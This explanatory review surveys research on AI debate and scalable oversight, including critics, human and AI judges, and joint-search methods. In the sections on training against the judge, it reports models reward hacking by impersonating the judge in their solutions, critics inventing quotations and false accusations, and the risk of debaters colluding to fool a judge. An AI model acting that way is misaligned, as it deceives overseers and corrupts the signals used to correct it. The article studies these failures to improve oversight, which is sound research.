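People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the outcome is easy to state. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping, raising the model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it slightly to 0.43.

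The method is only as good as the world model's forecasts. If the world model wrongly predicted that a faulty brand of television would work well, training would reward the assistant for recommending that brand. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages. For example, it might leave out a security flaw that nobody discovers for years.

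### Opponents or partners?

An assistance game needs a prior probability distribution over human goals, and a wrong prior can produce an AI that ignores correction. Debate doesn't need this prior. In the holiday example, the verdict reflects the traveller's preferences, so neither debater has to start with a list of everything the traveller might want. But debate does rely on judges responding to arguments in a way that makes lies harder to defend than to refute. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate avoid this issue by treating human judgements as correct by definition.

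An assistance game describes what an AI should do while it is unsure what someone wants, including when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls the human in debate a "passive judge", in contrast to its own model, where the human is an active player. For tasks with many steps, Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action. The debaters could argue about whether to ask the user a question, but the rules of debate don't determine when asking is worthwhile.

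Debate and assistance games differ most in their rewards. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that could serve as the reward, and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. An assistance game avoids this problem by definition, because the shared reward is whatever the person really wants. In training, however, somebody has to calculate that reward. The Minecraft researchers could do so because they had chosen the house plan themselves.

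Having debaters oppose each other also has drawbacks. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theory mostly assumes debaters know how the judge will decide, whereas real debaters have to learn this from verdicts. In one of its examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. One leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the opponent says, while the other leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the opponent gives.

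If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the uninformative argument, and the opponent agrees, the proposer wins every time and never changes its answer. With random starting choices, this happens one time in four, so over 1,000 rounds the expected number of mistakes is at least 250. The usual objective allows such an opponent because, in the worst case, the opponent faces arguments that nobody could refute and loses every round, so all its strategies count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided. An opponent that always contradicts the proposer then does best, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

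Even with this fix, they construct a problem in which opposed debaters can get half the answers wrong while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They conclude that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But they assume that the cooperating debaters try to minimise mistakes, and these debaters never see the correct answers. Developers who don't know the answers couldn't reward debaters for being right, so the result doesn't remove the risk of collusion.

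Cooperation between debaters doesn't solve the problem of an unreliable judge. If cooperating debaters would make up to d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. The debaters' error rate may never approach the share of verdicts that are wrong, as it eventually would in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess.

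A model of the judge's beliefs could help correct for mistakes that remain after a debate. Lang and Forré suggest combining belief models with amplified oversight, and extending assistance games to people with faulty beliefs. For example, suppose a judge tends to overlook security flaws unless a critic shows a working attack. A learner that modelled this tendency would treat the judge's approval as weak evidence that a program is safe if the critic had only described a possible flaw, and as stronger evidence if the critic had tried an attack and failed. The critic would still be needed to supply evidence, which a belief model can't create. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works, and it would require developers to know which mistakes the judge makes.

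## Does debate give a better training signal in experiments?

Early results on debate were mixed, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton's team let weak AI judges see everything the debaters could see in 2024, the advantage shrank or disappeared. None of these studies trained AI debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate, but the researchers still told each debater which answer to defend. Some later studies let models choose their own answers, and the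 most important change was using debate to train the model that answers the question.

### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label answers as right or wrong. A stronger model proposed a solution, then acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with it. The proposer and critic argued their cases for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so its only disadvantage was lower skill.

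The main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer is the judge's only adviser and defends its solution with nobody replying. This baseline can make debate look better than it is if the judge is gullible. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment in which the judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. Elasky and colleagues made their version fairer by letting the adviser defend its own answer instead of assigning it one that might be wrong.

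The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers knew the correct answers and used them only for scoring. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
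| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In training, a model is rewarded for each wrong solution the judge approves.

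Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than a judge who saw only the answer and the judge also checked the criticism. With gpt-oss, judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Judges with a critic had started to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

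Rebuttals made almost no difference in the successful pairings, where judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The theory of debate relies on later turns to narrow a dispute down to something the judge can settle, and this experiment gives little evidence that they did. The critic was also free to agree, and no participant was trained to win. In the comments on the forum version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

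### Training against the judge

A judge may be accurate at first but much less accurate once a model has been trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, it also read a critique, and one network learned both the solver and critic roles. The judge voted eight times, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and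 the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the plain judge and the correct answers, or about 45% of the gap. After the peak, accuracy fell under the plain judge while reward kept rising, but with debate it stayed near its peak for much longer. This difference matters more in practice, because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

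Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not impersonate either late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Debate training used a learning rate four times lower than the method it was compared with, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Slower learning alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

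Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to compare, which is closer to how RLHF collects human preferences. The solver exploited this judge even faster than the baseline judge.

Another test used a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its reply limited to fewer than fifty words. A critique helped this judge less, but letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. Rebuttals can therefore be useful in training when the judge is very weak, though they added nothing for the normal judge.

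### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic's reward also depends on persuading the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge preferred longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers had to penalise critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

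The limits didn't make the critic honest. It used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training it to win overrode that instruction. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this partly acceptable, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate. The critic is meant to attack that answer as hard as possible, even by lying. But the limit on length might also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Because one network plays both parts, discarding the critic's messages doesn't remove what the network learned by writing them. The experiments did not test whether a model that practises false accusations becomes less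 honest elsewhere.

Training the critic to persuade the judge of the truth also proved difficult. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can detect a wrong solution can still fail to convince a weak judge that it is wrong.

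Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those the judge rated highest. On programming questions, selecting solutions this way reduced accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting stronger critiques brought no measurable further gain. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

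The results may differ because the studies applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Selecting the best of 10 or 20 attempts applies much less pressure than a long training run, in which a solver can learn tricks that work on a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic might start to help only under that stronger pressure. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, too few to distinguish small effects from noise.

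### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true statement or the false one. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people who started with true and false beliefs about the general topic.

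| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consulted one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after reading a debate and after both kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 in each case). Voting did best, while discussing the debate in a group added nothing beyond reading it. Even after a debate, individuals chose the false statement more than four times in ten. Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the adviser had to argue for the false statement in half of the sessions, which the adviser in Elasky and colleagues' experiment never had to do.

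The result on related questions is not evidence that the correction carried over. Its p-value was 1.0, so the data give no reason to think that true accuracy was above chance. Carro and colleagues infer transfer from the similar final scores, 57.6% and 58.4%, but the uncertainty interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which includes a large loss as well as full transfer.

The title also overstates the result for AI judges. Carro and colleagues tested eight models without giving them any prior belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly after the debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other six showed no significant change. Several of the stronger models were already at least 84% accurate before the debate, so they had fewer errors to correct than people did.

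People also respond to how debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Extra length had the largest effect, at 11.1 points, but no single style had a statistically significant effect by itself.

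This shows that an opponent doesn't cancel out the effect of rhetoric. We can't infer how large that effect would be in practice, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain some of that gap.

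Among people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling people to focus on physical evidence might therefore improve their verdicts, but someone would have to test this, because better judges may simply be more likely to look at such evidence.

### Looking for the point in dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with collaboration. Two expert models answer a difficult multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each tries to identify the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The exchange lasts up to five turns, and a weaker model reads it and chooses an answer.

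The researchers tested this on 620 graduate-level questions on which exactly one expert had started with the correct answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their average accuracy was:

| What the judge relies on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
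| Separate advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint search | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Always trusting the stronger expert* | *64.4%* | *64.9%* | *64.6%* |

The average gain over debate was 12.9 percentage points, but most of it came from one pair of experts. With the other pair, the judge did better when it read their advice separately. Always trusting the stronger expert would have been slightly more accurate overall, though a judge wouldn't normally know which expert was stronger.

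The judge had little influence on these results. The experts agreed by the end at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected the error. With stronger judges, which could make use of the arguments, debate worked slightly better than the joint search.

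Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason honestly, and did not train the experts. If developers used these verdicts as rewards, the experts would earn nearly the maximum reward for agreeing on anything. Joint search may be a good way to combine advice from honest models, but this experiment gives no reason to expect joint search to keep them honest.

### Does misleading the judge still pay?

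The studies differ in what the judge lacked and in how hard the models tried to win:

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | How the models learned to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI | Skill | Prompts only |
| Arcadia Alignment | Weaker AI | Skill | Selection among samples |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI | Skill | Reinforcement learning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI | Expert knowledge | Prompts only, and the joint search had no contest |
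| Carro and colleagues | People and AI | Knowledge of the topic | Prompts only |
| Liu and colleagues | People | The original story | Prompts only |

Experiments that rely on prompting measure how well a judge does before any debater has been trained against it, so they can't show whether the judge would remain reliable under training. Even a large gain in accuracy might disappear once the debaters learned what the judge favours. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes directly measuring how much a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

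Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence on that incentive. Their critic made it harder for the solver to win approval with a wrong answer, and the solver's most blatant tricks disappeared. However, the critic could still gain by misleading the judge, and only a limit on the length of the critic's output kept the game balanced. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could instead work together to fool the judge.

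The training experiment also provides little evidence about hidden actions, such as concealing a failed installation, because a judge of mathematics can read the whole solution. None of these studies trained a critic to inspect what an agent had done.

In every experiment, the researchers knew the correct answers. Debate is most needed where nobody does, as in open-ended research or a choice between conflicting values. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to distinguish flattery or plausible rhetoric from sound reasoning in such cases. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for correct answers. That would show whether the trained model satisfies the stronger judge, but not whether that judge is right. Suppose a debate persuades someone that an assistant should put a patient's peace of mind ahead of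 full candour. An accuracy score could not show whether they had come to understand their own values better or had been talked out of them.
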